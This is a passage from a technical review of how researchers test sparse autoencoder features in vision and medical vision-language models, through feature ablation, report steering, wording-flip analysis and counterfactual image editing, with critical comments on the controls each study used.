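### Birds and scenes

The blue jay experiment by Stevens and colleagues is one of the clearest demonstrations of the method. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on patch activations from layer 11 of CLIP's 12-layer image encoder, using ImageNet photographs. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise 200 bird species from the encoder's summary token, with 79.9 percent accuracy. A user selects patches in a photograph, looks at the features active there, suppresses one, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

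In all four examples they give, the new answer makes sense to a birdwatcher:

| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker, similar but without blue plumage |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a gray chest |
| Canada warbler | Dark markings like a necklace | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
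| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow, which has similar wing bars but no red |

The new species is better evidence than the change itself. General damage could also have changed the answer from "blue jay", but with 199 other species possible, it would be less likely to produce one that differs in just the suppressed trait. Even so, a damaged activation may well produce the second-ranked species, which for a blue jay is probably a similar bird. Suppressing a control feature of equal strength on the same photograph would have helped to rule this out.

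Stevens and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a vision-only encoder, with a classifier that labels each patch of a scene. They suppressed a sand feature in every patch of a beach photograph. The labels on the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while those elsewhere stayed much the same. They show similar results for a painting, a toilet, a bed and cars. This test is more demanding than the bird test in one respect, because changes in the rest of the picture would reveal off-target effects. But much of the specificity comes from where the feature is active. The sand feature is presumably inactive on a patch of sky, so suppressing it there may change very little, whatever the feature means. Suppressing the car feature also removed a van, which suggests that the feature covers more kinds of vehicle than its name implies.

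The evidence consists of four birds and five scenes. Stevens and colleagues describe it as qualitative and acknowledge that finding features to manipulate still takes manual exploration. They don't report how many features they tried before finding these, or how often suppressing blue feathers changes the prediction across all the blue jays in the collection. Their experiments show that such effects exist in CLIP and DINOv2, but not that they are typical. The bird classifier was also added to CLIP separately, so we can't tell from this result whether CLIP would use blue feathers when comparing the photograph with the caption "blue jay".

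Testing on a whole dataset solves part of this problem. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppresses CLIP features and measures whether performance improves on tasks with a known distraction. One task is classifying gender in photographs of celebrities' faces, where it suppresses features for blond hair. Another uses typographic attacks, in which words written in a picture mislead the model. Damage to the model is a less likely explanation for an improvement than for a decline, because random damage rarely makes a classifier better.

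Improving a model by removing a feature doesn't prove that the feature represents the concept it is named after. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* makes this objection to an experiment on language models, in which researchers made a classifier less biased by removing gender-related features. The post argues that removing features for a few specific words would have been enough, so success doesn't require features for gender as a concept. Similarly, removing a feature that responds only to the bright line of a chest drain could improve a pneumothorax classifier, and a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the feature represents "signs of treatment" in general.

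### Spatial relations in a generative model

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) reports per-feature results with both a random control and an unrelated task. It gives more detail than the work by Batra and colleagues on spatial features, but it is not an independent replication, because the teams overlap and both studies use the same model, LLaVA-MORE, and much the same selection procedure.

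For each feature, the researchers projected its direction out of the text tokens at the feature's own layer and left the image tokens unchanged. They then asked the model about pictures in a collection called Visual Spatial Reasoning, which covers dozens of relations such as "left of" and "under". Each feature had its own test set, built from the examples that activated it most and centred on the relation it seemed to encode. The unrelated task consisted of general yes-or-no questions about photographs, and the controls were random features from the same layer. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for eight of the eleven features:

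| Relation | Spatial questions | Feature removed, spatial | Random feature removed, spatial | Feature removed, general |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above | 341 | −15.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Across from | 94 | −13.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Below | 277 | −11.2 | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| Under | 589 | −10.9 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Left of | 210 | −10.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| At the right side of | 480 | −10.0 | −2.7 | −0.3 |
| Beside | 188 | −8.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
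| At the back of | 94 | −5.9 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

Naghashyar and colleagues summarise the drops as 9 to 16 points on spatial questions and at most 1 point on general ones. The spatial range describes their six leading features, although the smallest drop among those was 8 points, and the smallest across all eleven features was 5.9. With 94 questions, a drop of 5.9 points is five or six answers, and for that feature the probability the model gave to its answers hardly changed. The drops for "above" and "under" involve more than 50 answers each and are much harder to attribute to luck.

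The difference between spatial and general questions is large and consistent, but the design exaggerates it somewhat. The spatial test sets contain the examples on which each feature fires most strongly, so projection removes the most there. On general questions, the activations probably have a smaller component along the same direction, so projection changes them less. Projecting out the random features probably also changes less, because they were not matched for strength and their directions may barely overlap with the activations. A change of equal size along some other active direction would have been a better control.

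It is also unclear what the model lost. The features may represent a relation the model perceived in the picture, or they may represent the word "above" in the question. Projection at the text tokens would affect both. Naghashyar and colleagues also filtered their features with neutral prompts, which is evidence against the features detecting only the word, but the spatial features of Batra and colleagues stayed almost as active when a grey picture replaced the real one. Questions that need no picture could separate the two explanations, such as whether a plate is below a cup if the cup is above the plate. If removing the features also makes the model answer those questions incorrectly, it has lost the meaning of the word.

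The results don't show how specific each feature is within the spatial domain either. Removing the "left of" feature might also worsen the model's answers to questions about "under", but the researchers tested each feature only on its own relation. They say that fully validating causality will take more detailed ablation and steering studies, and that they tested only one model.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

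A null result is evidence that the model doesn't use the concept only if the test could have found an effect. To check this, a researcher should replace the entire activation at the same layer with an average, which should change the output considerably. If it doesn't, the model doesn't depend on that layer for this question, and no single feature there could have mattered. The researcher should also check the confidence interval. If removing a feature while the model reads 40 X-rays changes accuracy by between −15 and +12 points, a large effect in either direction is still possible.

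The concept may also be spread over several features, as when an effusion feature splits into left and right ones. If a patient has fluid on both sides, removing either feature alone might not change the answer, while removing both would. The eleven spatial features include three more for "above" or "on top of", and removing each one alone lowered the score by 6.4 to 7.9 points, so LLaVA-MORE seems to have several features for nearly the same relation.

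The number of features involved can be far larger. In the RAVEL test, researchers used an automatic search to look for the smallest set of features that would transfer a city's country from one sentence to another. Depending on the type of SAE, it selected 2,828, 3,654 or 12,900 of about 65,000 features. Those sets were probably larger than necessary, since between 40 and 59 percent of the selected features were active in fewer than eight contexts. Still, even a concept as simple as a city's country can evidently be spread over more than one feature. Researchers can test whether a concept is spread out in this way by removing groups of related features, with equally large groups of matched features as controls. They can also project out the direction of a linear probe for the concept.

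Later layers may also restore the removed concept. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the activation, so a later layer can recompute the concept from patches or directions that the intervention left unchanged. To check this, a researcher can train linear probes for the concept at several layers and apply them after the ablation. If the probe just after the altered layer fails but a later one succeeds, the model has recovered the information. Repeating the removal at every later layer should then reveal the effect of losing the concept.

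The intervention may also have been at the wrong layer or token. In MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues collected image activations only from the last of 1,369 image tokens. If the language model gets a finding from the other 1,368, or has already copied it into the text tokens by layer 15, removing a feature from that one token will have no effect. The researcher would have to repeat the test across layers and tokens, which also means training more SAEs.

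The apparent effect of removing a feature also depends on which output is tested. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes an experiment on Gemma 3 in which removing a single French feature suppressed the model's ability to write French but left its comprehension of French and its score on a general reasoning test intact. A researcher who had tested only comprehension would have reported no effect.

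The conclusion that the model doesn't use the concept is reasonable only after these checks, and it applies only to the output tested, as with the direction estimate in the neutrino network.

### Visual information that MedGemma underuses

Some null results in medical VLMs are likely to be genuine. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared MedGemma-4B, a generative model, with MedSigLIP, the contrastive model its image encoder comes from. They tested how well each model could diagnose skin diseases from photographs by choosing from the same list of names, without any training on the task. They did not use SAEs or alter any activations.

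MedSigLIP, the image encoder in MedGemma, was more accurate than the full model on all four collections tested, by 7.7 to 13.2 points and 10.3 on average. On Fitzpatrick17k, which has 20 diseases, MedSigLIP scored 28.4 percent and MedGemma 16.7 percent. The encoder contains much more information about the diseases than these low scores suggest. A linear probe trained on its features using 3,100 labelled photographs reached 66.3 percent, while MedGemma reached only 47.3 percent after fine-tuning on the same photographs.

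A probe shows only what information can be read from a model's internal representations, so the comparison in which neither model had labelled examples is more informative. But MedSigLIP answered by comparing vectors and the other model by choosing from a written list, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty with the format rather than a failure to use the image.

Wang and colleagues then covered the lesion in 200 photographs. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 88 percent of them, typically basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The standard prompt discouraged it from declining by telling it to choose the most likely condition from a list. Asking it to describe the lesion first raised the refusal rate from 12 to 72 percent, even though that prompt also ended with a choice from a list. MedGemma could evidently detect that something was wrong with the picture, but this rarely affected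 its answer under the standard prompt.

The description step also changed the model's attention, the weights it uses to draw information from earlier tokens. On Fitzpatrick17k, the share of attention going to image tokens rose from 2.85 to 3.98 percent, and accuracy rose from 16.7 to 24.8 percent. It's hard to know how the two increases are related. The attention figure is an average over every word the model generates, and with the new prompt many of those words are descriptions, which require information from the image. The share when the model generates the diagnosis could have changed by a different amount. A small share of attention can also carry decisive information.

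Adding a short clinical description of each disease to the list also raised accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k, to 24.0 percent. Here Wang and colleagues included proper controls. Generic dermatology text of the same length gave 16.7 percent, no better than the names alone, and descriptions assigned to the wrong diseases gave 12.7 percent. The improvement therefore came from the content of the descriptions, not the length of the prompt. This does not show that the model made better use of the image, because correct descriptions could also have made it less likely to default to a familiar disease.

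The gap seems to extend beyond skin. On chest X-rays with five possible findings, a probe trained on eight examples per class scored 59.3 percent, while MedGemma scored 36.1 percent without training. This comparison favours the probe, which had labelled examples. The same pattern appeared in tissue slides, blood cells and CT images.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that controlled interventions are needed to establish whether the model causally relies on visual information. Feature ablation could be one such intervention. A researcher could remove a validated feature, such as one for an irregular lesion border, from every patch in MedGemma's image encoder and measure the effect on three outputs: the similarity between image and diagnosis in MedSigLIP, MedGemma's direct answer, and its answer after a description. If the similarity changes and the direct answer doesn't, the encoder has the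 information but the language model isn't using it. If the answer after a description does change, the lack of effect is limited to the direct prompt.

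## Steering the reports and answers a model writes

When a generative VLM writes a whole report, researchers often steer a feature instead of removing it. They add a multiple α of the feature's direction to the activation,

x′ = x + αdⱼ

and read what the model writes. With a positive α, an effusion feature should make the model report an effusion. With a negative α, it should make the model leave one out. Steering adds the same amount to every activation, whether or not the feature was active there.

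### Why free text is harder to test

A generative model chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written. Suppose steering makes a report begin with "A right chest tube is in place". The model may then mention a pneumothorax because of that sentence, even if the steered feature is unrelated to pneumothorax. A researcher can avoid this by feeding the model the report it wrote without steering, word by word, and measuring how steering changes the probability of the next word, for instance "small" instead of "no" before "pleural effusion". But this doesn't test what the model would write on its own.

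Positive steering may also have little effect because the report already mentions the concept. If the unsteered report describes effusions on both sides, strengthening an effusion feature can add little, so a lack of change doesn't show whether the feature is named correctly. Negative steering often has nothing to remove, because most findings are absent from most reports.

Researchers then have to judge how steering changed the report. Counting mentions of a term doesn't work well, since "no pleural effusion" and "small pleural effusion" both contain the term, and a report can describe fluid without using it. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to compare the reports written with and without steering. Bouzid and colleagues had it give two scores from 0 to 1. The on-target score measures how much the report changed in the intended direction on the concept in the feature's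 name, and the off-target score measures how much the rest of the report changed. Neither score involves the X-ray, so a report can get a perfect on-target score for describing an effusion that the X-ray doesn't show.

### Steering MAIRA-2

Bouzid and colleagues' SAE for layer 15 of MAIRA-2 has 16,384 features, of which 256 are active on an average token. They trained it on data from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. They accidentally reversed the sizes of the SAE's Matryoshka groups, so the first group, which should be the smallest, held half the features. They say this seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable, but they don't expect it to change their findings significantly.

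GPT-4o named each feature from 50 text excerpts in which a placeholder replaced each image. It then tested the name on up to 200 other excerpts using detection scoring. Only 288 features, or 1.8 percent, had an F1 above 0.75, while 46 percent scored below 0.5. An F1 of 0.75 is only slightly above the 0.67 that a name fitting every excerpt would get. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the names tended to be too broad. Adding the radiologist's findings to each excerpt in place of the image did not produce more interpretable features.

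To test steering in a best case, the researchers took features with an F1 above 0.85, added some that fire often, and dropped those that describe only the model's input, such as a note that no earlier image exists. This left 67 features. They tried strengths from 1 to 100 and settled on 10, adding the feature's direction, multiplied by 10, to the activation at every token of the prompt and the report. Activations at this layer have an average length of about 22, so if the direction has length 1, as is usual, the added vector is almost half as long as the average activation. Steering also alters the earlier image tokens, which the SAE's training data left out.

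Bouzid and colleagues steered the reports for 7,906 validation studies, and GPT-4o compared each one with its unsteered version. A score above 0.1 counted as a change. No feature produced purely on-target changes in more than 11.3 percent of reports. Across all features, GPT-4o found no change in about 35 percent of cases. Off-target changes were more common than on-target ones overall. Three features, labeled rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone notifications, caused off-target changes in more than half of the reports and almost no on-target changes.

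The table describes one report for each of five features:

| Feature's name, shortened | Detection F1 | What changed in the report | On-target score | Off-target score |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| No comparison with earlier images | 0.79 | "Lower" lung volumes became "low", and "unchanged" became "unremarkable" | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Clear lungs | 0.87 | A new opacity, possibly pneumonia, disappeared | 1.0 | 0.0 |
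| Pleural effusion | 0.84 | A small left effusion appeared, and a possible infection became possible atelectasis | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Immediate notification by telephone | 0.86 | A pneumothorax and a second effusion appeared, but no telephone call | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Scoliosis | 0.90 | Calcified lymph nodes and surgical wires appeared, but no scoliosis | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Of the five features, the scoliosis feature has the best detection score and the worst steering result. Bouzid and colleagues also saw no strong association between the two scores across the whole set. A good steering score does not show that an intervention is safe. In the clear-lungs example, the intervention deleted a mention of suspected pneumonia, and the judge gave it the maximum score.

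In the effusion example, the off-target change may follow from the concept, since effusion and atelectasis often occur together. The researchers say most off-target changes have no such explanation. Some arise because the original report was vague. If it said only that nothing significant had changed, and the steered report lists each organ, the judge counts the extra detail as a large change.

They regard the additions in the telephone example as unrelated to the feature. But doctors usually telephone about urgent findings, and a pneumothorax can be one. The feature may represent urgency and be named after a sentence that tends to accompany urgent findings. One report can't settle this, but counting how often the steered reports gained urgent findings and how often they gained minor ones could.

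Bouzid and colleagues consider other reasons for the poor results. The SAE may not have separated the concepts properly, MAIRA-2 may not represent them as single directions, or the method may need to choose which tokens to alter and by how much. Among the 50 features selected for their F1 alone, those that fired more often in the training data steered somewhat better (rank correlation 0.40), perhaps because the model had learned them better. Features that worked well with a positive strength also tended to work well with a negative one (correlation 0.90). The researchers take this as a sign that the features are roughly linear. The correlation could also arise because some features have broad names, such as "interval change in disease findings", which cover so much of a report that many rewrites would affect them.

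The scoring may be part of the problem. The judge's instructions define the off-target score as how far the rest of the report "stayed unchanged", but assign 0 to no change. The instructions included ten worked examples, and the scores in the table follow the intended scale, but the contradiction may have caused errors elsewhere. GPT-4o also named the features, tested the names and judged the steering, so a misunderstanding of a radiology term could affect all three steps.

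The study reports no steering with random directions or matched controls, so we can't tell how many of the off-target changes came from the particular features and how many would have followed from steering by the same amount in any direction.

### Choosing features by the errors they affect

One can also select features by how removing them changes the report, rather than by their names. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, did this for RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, three models that write chest X-ray reports. They describe their work as the first use of SAE steering for medical reports, although Bouzid and colleagues had steered MAIRA-2 a year earlier.

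They measured report quality mainly with GREEN, a language model that compares a generated report with the radiologist's and counts matched findings and clinically significant errors:

GREEN score = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on activations from 3,000 training studies. At four layers, they kept the roughly 500 features whose average strength differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They set each feature to zero while the model wrote 100 validation reports, then counted the errors again. A feature became a candidate for suppression if removing it reduced one of four types of error, and a candidate for boosting if removing it increased one.

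The final intervention zeroes the harmful features and doubles the helpful ones, then adds a fraction of the resulting change to the original activation. Adding the change, rather than substituting the SAE's full reconstruction, keeps reconstruction error out of the result. The researchers tuned the fraction and the number of features on 200 validation reports. The best fraction for RadVLM was 0.2, which weakened harmful features and strengthened helpful ones by 20 percent each.

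On 3,314 held-out reports from MIMIC-CXR, the average GREEN score rose from 27.7 to 28.8 percent for RadVLM, from 28.5 to 31.4 for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3 to 24.9 for CheXOne. All three gains were statistically significant. The researchers then applied the RadVLM settings without changes to IU-Xray, a collection from Indiana University, where the score rose from 49.7 to 53.6 percent. The error counts for RadVLM are less encouraging:

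| Significant errors | MIMIC-CXR, unsteered | MIMIC-CXR, steered | IU-Xray, unsteered | IU-Xray, steered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | 2,140 | 2,363 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | 6,498 | 5,648 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | 203 | 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | 310 | 245 |
| False or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | 414 | 317 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | 9,565 | 8,852 |

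On MIMIC-CXR, steering increased the total number of errors but also improved the score. This can happen because recovering a missing finding both adds a match and removes an error. For example, a report with 2 matched findings and 4 errors scores 2/6, or 0.33. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report has 3 matches and 5 errors, and its score rises to 3/8, or 0.38.

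Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a shift towards more complete reports. They argue that the extra false findings don't indicate dangerous fabrication, because other quality measures also improved and some of the features involved fire on repeated or routine phrases. But no radiologist reviewed the additions. In one of their IU-Xray examples, steering added an effusion and atelectasis to a correct report of a normal study.

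The screening results also raise doubts about individual features. Of about 500 features screened at layer 16, the strongest candidate for preventing severity errors had an effect of five errors per 100 reports. At layer 24, 494 of 500 features increased false findings when removed individually. It is unlikely that nearly every feature has its own role in preventing them. Disturbing that layer may add false findings whichever feature is removed, or the unsteered reports used for comparison may have had unusually few.

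Removing random features at the same layers would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report no such control. The gains on held-out data show that the combined intervention has a reproducible effect, but not that the effect depends on these particular features, because strengthening other active features might also make a report more thorough.

The study's title refers to another finding, that the features worth boosting had similar effects on the four types of error across the three models, while the features worth suppressing did not. Averaged over the top features, the effects had cosine similarities between models of 0.91 to 0.95 for boosting and as low as 0.25 for suppression. Similar effects don't imply shared concepts, because a feature for effusions and a feature for old fractures can reduce the number of missing findings equally well.

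Nooralahzadeh and colleagues explicitly identify features by their effects, not by clinical meaning. For 12 RadVLM features, they also looked at the three places where each fired most strongly and suggested a pattern. Removing one feature at layer 16 caused 37 more missing findings in 100 reports, the most of any feature removed at that layer. It fired most strongly on old rib fractures and a nerve stimulator, so they suggested the pattern was "incidental findings". But the feature was active in all 9,951 validation studies they examined, which makes the suggestion doubtful.

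Unnamed features can show that a model's errors depend on particular parts of its activations, but not that the model relies on a domain concept, because no one has specified a concept to test. A researcher could still use the screen to find candidate features. If removing a feature makes the model omit findings, they could check whether those findings are mostly effusions, name the feature accordingly, and test the name on new patients.

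### Answers that change with the wording

Yes-or-no answers are easier to score than reports, but they depend on the wording of the question. A model may answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) built a set of such rewordings and looked for features that could explain the changed answers, which they call flips.

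They studied MedGemma-4B with an existing SAE of 16,384 features at layer 17. For 158 flips, they compared the features active at the last token of the original and reworded questions. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most. It fired at 280 to 386 on formal questions such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly?" and below 50 on casual ones such as "Can you see cardiomegaly?" To check that it wasn't responding to the word "evidence", they used the word in a casual question, and the feature fired at only 68. It fired at 312 on "Is cardiomegaly present?" and at 23 on "Big heart?"

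Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature represents formality and makes the model less likely to answer yes. The evidence that it represents formality is weak, because "Big heart?" also differs from its formal counterpart in length and grammar. One of their five sample flips also contradicts their conclusion, since the model answered no to "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

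For the causal test, they set the feature to its strength on the original question while the model answered the reworded one. On average, this undid 45 percent of the change in the margin between yes and no, and it reversed 23 of the 158 flips. The same procedure had little effect on 158 pairs where the answer had stayed the same. That control is weak if the feature had changed less in those pairs, because the intervention would then have been smaller. The share of the change undone was similar for every finding, from 40 to 48 percent, as expected if the feature tracks the wording rather than a disease.

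They then set the feature to zero for all inputs and tested 4,407 questions about MIMIC-CXR images. The flip rate is the percentage of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer:

| Intervention on MedGemma-4B | Flip rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15.6 | 78.2 |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8 | 76.9 |
| Control feature of similar strength set to zero | 15.4 | 78.1 |
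| Every question reworded to a standard form | 12.4 | 77.6 |
| Standard form, and feature 3818 set to zero | 9.2 | 76.1 |

This is the only one of the three studies with a matched control, and the difference is large. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, removing the feature lowered the flip rate from 42.4 to 33.8 percent. But one control isn't enough to tell how unusual the effect is. Wording evidently affects several features, since four others that changed strongly between wordings each reduced flips by at least 18 percent, compared with 31 percent for feature 3818.

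The intervention could also reduce flips by pushing nearly every answer towards yes. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure how false positives and false negatives changed, but they found that showing the model another patient's X-ray changed slightly more answers after the intervention (32.4 percent) than before it (30.8 percent), which counts against that explanation. This check matters because a model can be consistent by ignoring the image. MedGemma-27B flipped less often than the 4B model on the same questions, but it gave the same answer to 85 percent of them when a blank image replaced the X-ray.

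The study's baselines are inconsistent. In its main comparison of models, MedGemma-4B has an accuracy of 88.3 percent on MIMIC-CXR and a flip rate of 6.7 percent. That comparison counts flips per rewording, which would lower the flip rate but doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. The intervention test also used more MIMIC-CXR questions than the 3,266 left after a language model removed rewordings that changed the meaning, so some of the flips in the test may have been correct answers to different questions.

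### Which Gemma the dictionary came from

Sadanandan and Behzadan write that MedGemma-4B and the SAE both belong to Gemma 2, a family of Google language models. But their appendix names an SAE from a collection that covers Gemma 3, according to Google's *Gemma Scope 2*. The "2" is the collection's version number. The original Gemma Scope, by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), does cover Gemma 2, but only models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Because that collection covers no 4-billion-parameter model, MedGemma-4B probably comes from Gemma 3 too, and the study probably gives the wrong generation.

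In that case the SAE suits the model's family but not its medical training. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind trained the collection on the general Gemma 3 models and adapted a version of each SAE to the chat models. Medical training may have shifted some directions or added ones that the SAE lacks. A feature for formal wording could easily still work, but a search for an interstitial lung disease feature might fail because the SAE was trained on little radiology.

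If MedGemma-4B came from Gemma 2, the dictionary's directions would have no known relation to its activations. Subtracting a direction could still change answers, so the measured drop in flips would still be valid, but there would be little reason to call that direction a feature of MedGemma. Measuring the reconstruction error on MedGemma's own activations would help determine whether the dictionary fits the model. The study reports that only 0.54 percent of the variance is unexplained but does not specify which model's activations were used.

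A related problem affects the choice of layer. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that feature 3818 rises from an average of 42 at layer 10 to 302 at layer 17, then falls to 89 at layer 25, but they don't explain how they followed one feature across layers. Each layer in the collection has its own SAE with arbitrary numbering, so feature 3818 at layer 10 would normally be unrelated to feature 3818 at layer 17.

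### When steering counts for or against a name

Steering supports a feature's name if it adds the concept to a report that lacked it, and steering other features at the same strength does not. For an effusion feature, the most informative comparisons are features for atelectasis and chest tubes. If all three add effusions about equally often, the model may simply mention common findings when its activations are disturbed. A judge who hasn't been told the feature's name could also compare the original and steered reports and pick the name from a list of ten. This is harder than confirming a given name, and it would reveal names that are too broad.

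Even when steering clearly works, it shows only that the feature affects what the model writes. The X-ray is the same before and after steering, so the test doesn't show that the feature responds to fluid in an image. A feature that fires on the word "effusion" in a patient's earlier report might have the same effect. To test whether the model uses the feature when it reads images, a researcher would have to remove the feature while the model processes X-rays that show an effusion, with no earlier report in the prompt, and see whether the model stops reporting the fluid.

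Failed steering is harder to interpret. It is evidence against a feature's name only if the concept was missing from the text before steering, the model normally mentions it in that part of a report, and steering other features works at the same layer and strength. The researcher should also try weaker and stronger steering, because a strength that suits one feature may have no effect with another or may damage the text.

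The scoliosis feature in MAIRA-2 meets some of these conditions. Steering it changed more than half of the reports, so the steering was strong enough to affect the text, but it almost never added scoliosis. This is fairly good evidence that the feature doesn't make the model report scoliosis, at least at that strength. The feature may still fire on mentions of scoliosis, as its detection score suggests. A language model uses its activations at one word to predict the next, so a feature that fires on "scoliosis" may promote whatever usually follows that word. The name would then correctly describe what activates the feature, but predicting its effect on a report would require a second name, based on the words it makes more likely.

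## Changing the image instead of the feature

Steering or removing a feature tests a direction that an SAE has learned. If that direction only partly matches the concept, or the feature is mislabeled, the result is weak evidence about the concept itself. Editing the image avoids this problem. If a VLM stops reporting a pneumothorax after someone paints out the chest drain, the drain mattered for that answer, whether or not the SAE has a feature for drains.

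Editing the image requires neither an SAE nor access to activations, so it also works on commercial models that users can reach only over the internet. But it doesn't show which part of the model produced the effect, and it may change more of the image than the researcher intended.

### Blurring a region or adding a mark

Researchers can blur or cover the region where a feature fires and measure how the output changes. Covering the region with a black box adds sharp edges that may themselves affect the output, so blurring is often better. A blurred patch still looks unusual, so researchers also blur a region of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control. This region should contain about as much detail as the target, because blurring empty background changes little whatever the model relies on. For the edge of a collapsed lung, a good control is the edge of the other lung.

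Blurring the patch where a feature fires may leave the evidence for the concept untouched, because some features fire away from their evidence. Han and colleagues found this with the CLIP features for "three" and "knight in armour". A researcher who blurs the wrong patch might wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't matter. The patches that Han and colleagues' tracing method picks out are a better target, and slightly better even for features that fire on their own evidence.

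The opposite edit adds a mark, such as a hospital's letter in the corner of an X-ray, to images that lack it. The researcher then knows exactly which pixels changed. A model may react to any foreign object, so the control is another mark of similar size and contrast in the same place. This method suits shortcuts better than diseases, because a drawn lung disease usually doesn't look real the way a drawn letter can.

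Adding a cue and removing it can give different answers about whether the model relies on it. Drawing a drain on a healthy chest may raise the score for pneumothorax, while erasing a real drain may change nothing because the collapsed lung is still visible. The model uses drains as evidence in both cases, but its score depends on them only when other evidence is weak.

### Generated counterfactuals

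An image generator can add findings that nobody could draw by hand. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) edited real chest X-rays by giving a generator a text prompt that named one finding. A radiologist and a radiology resident each checked 400 edited images. They judged 93 percent realistic, and for six of the eight findings tested, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99 percent of images.

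The generator also added findings that were not in the prompt. An enlarged heart appeared in 92 percent of the images prompted for edema (fluid in the lung tissue), which makes medical sense, but also in 35 to 50 percent of the images prompted for each of the other findings. The generator was trained on a hospital's archive, where findings occur together, so it can reproduce the confounding that the edit was meant to remove.

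Cooke and colleagues then tested four models that read chest X-rays. When they added one finding at a time to X-rays that had none, the models' predictions for other findings also rose. The researchers interpret this as shortcut learning, in which a model treats any sign of illness as evidence for every disease. That may be partly right, but a model that predicts an enlarged heart on an edited image is often correct, because the heart in that image is enlarged. Two of the models also tended to predict edema whichever finding was added, which could be a shortcut or a reaction to traces left by the generator.

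A suitable control for the edited images would be the same X-ray passed through the generator with a prompt that adds nothing. Cooke and colleagues instead compared the edited images with the original X-rays. They acknowledge that the edited images may contain changes no human reader can see.

Other researchers have tried to limit such changes. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) confines each edit to a chosen region. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures how concentrated a change is. It encodes the image before and after the edit with a separate encoder, takes the difference Δ between the two vectors of d numbers, and computes

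sparsity = (√d − ‖Δ‖₁ ÷ ‖Δ‖₂) ÷ (√d − 1)

where ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖Δ‖₂ is the length of Δ. The result is 1 if only one number changes and 0 if all of them change equally. A high value is reassuring, but a low one is ambiguous, because neurons are often polysemantic and even a clean edit can change many of them.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids generators because it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier, what the generator learned as normal, or an artifact. It builds the edit from the image regions that influence the classifier. The result doesn't have to look realistic, so the method shows what counts as evidence for the classifier rather than how the classifier would respond to a real patient.

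### When SAE features guide the edit

Some methods use an SAE to guide the image generator. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) did this for image-only classifiers of cancer tissue slides. A slide is too large to process at once, so the classifier divides it into small tiles, encodes each one and combines the results. Qin and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the tile activations, found the feature most strongly associated with the target diagnosis, and moved the activations of selected tiles towards that feature. An image generator then produced new tiles from the altered activations, and the classifier classified the edited slide.

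For normal colon tissue, editing about 6 percent of the tiles raised the predicted probability of cancer to nearly 1. Changing the classifier's prediction for head and neck tumours without human papillomavirus required editing half of the tiles. As a control, Qin and colleagues edited the same number of randomly chosen tiles. In all nine tests, editing the tiles with the most weight in the classifier's decision had at least as large an effect as editing random ones. This control shows that the location of the edit matters, but not that its content does. To test the content, they could have edited the same tiles towards an unrelated concept, or redrawn them without changing the activations.

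Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases without knowing which method had made each image. In 58 of 60 assessments, they found the edited image matched the target diagnosis better than the original did. In 55 of 60, they rated it more plausible than the images from either of two simpler methods. The plausibility ratings compare generated images with one another, so they don't show that a pathologist would mistake the images for real tissue.

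One of the simpler methods, raising a single SAE feature, often produced artifacts or unrelated changes. Qin and colleagues therefore moved each tile towards a prototype, a typical pattern of many features for the concept. This gave better images but made it impossible to attribute the effect to one feature. The edit also depends on the SAE, because the generator creates the image from the altered activations. If a feature is mislabelled, the image will show the wrong thing, and only the pathologists reviewing it can detect the error.

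A researcher can also encode the edited image again and check whether the intended feature changed. When Gu and colleagues did this for bird photographs, they used an unedited reconstruction as the reference, so both images contained errors from the image decoder. Features of the encoder's summary token moved in the intended direction 87 percent of the time, far more often than the patch features did.

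### Visual Concept Ranking

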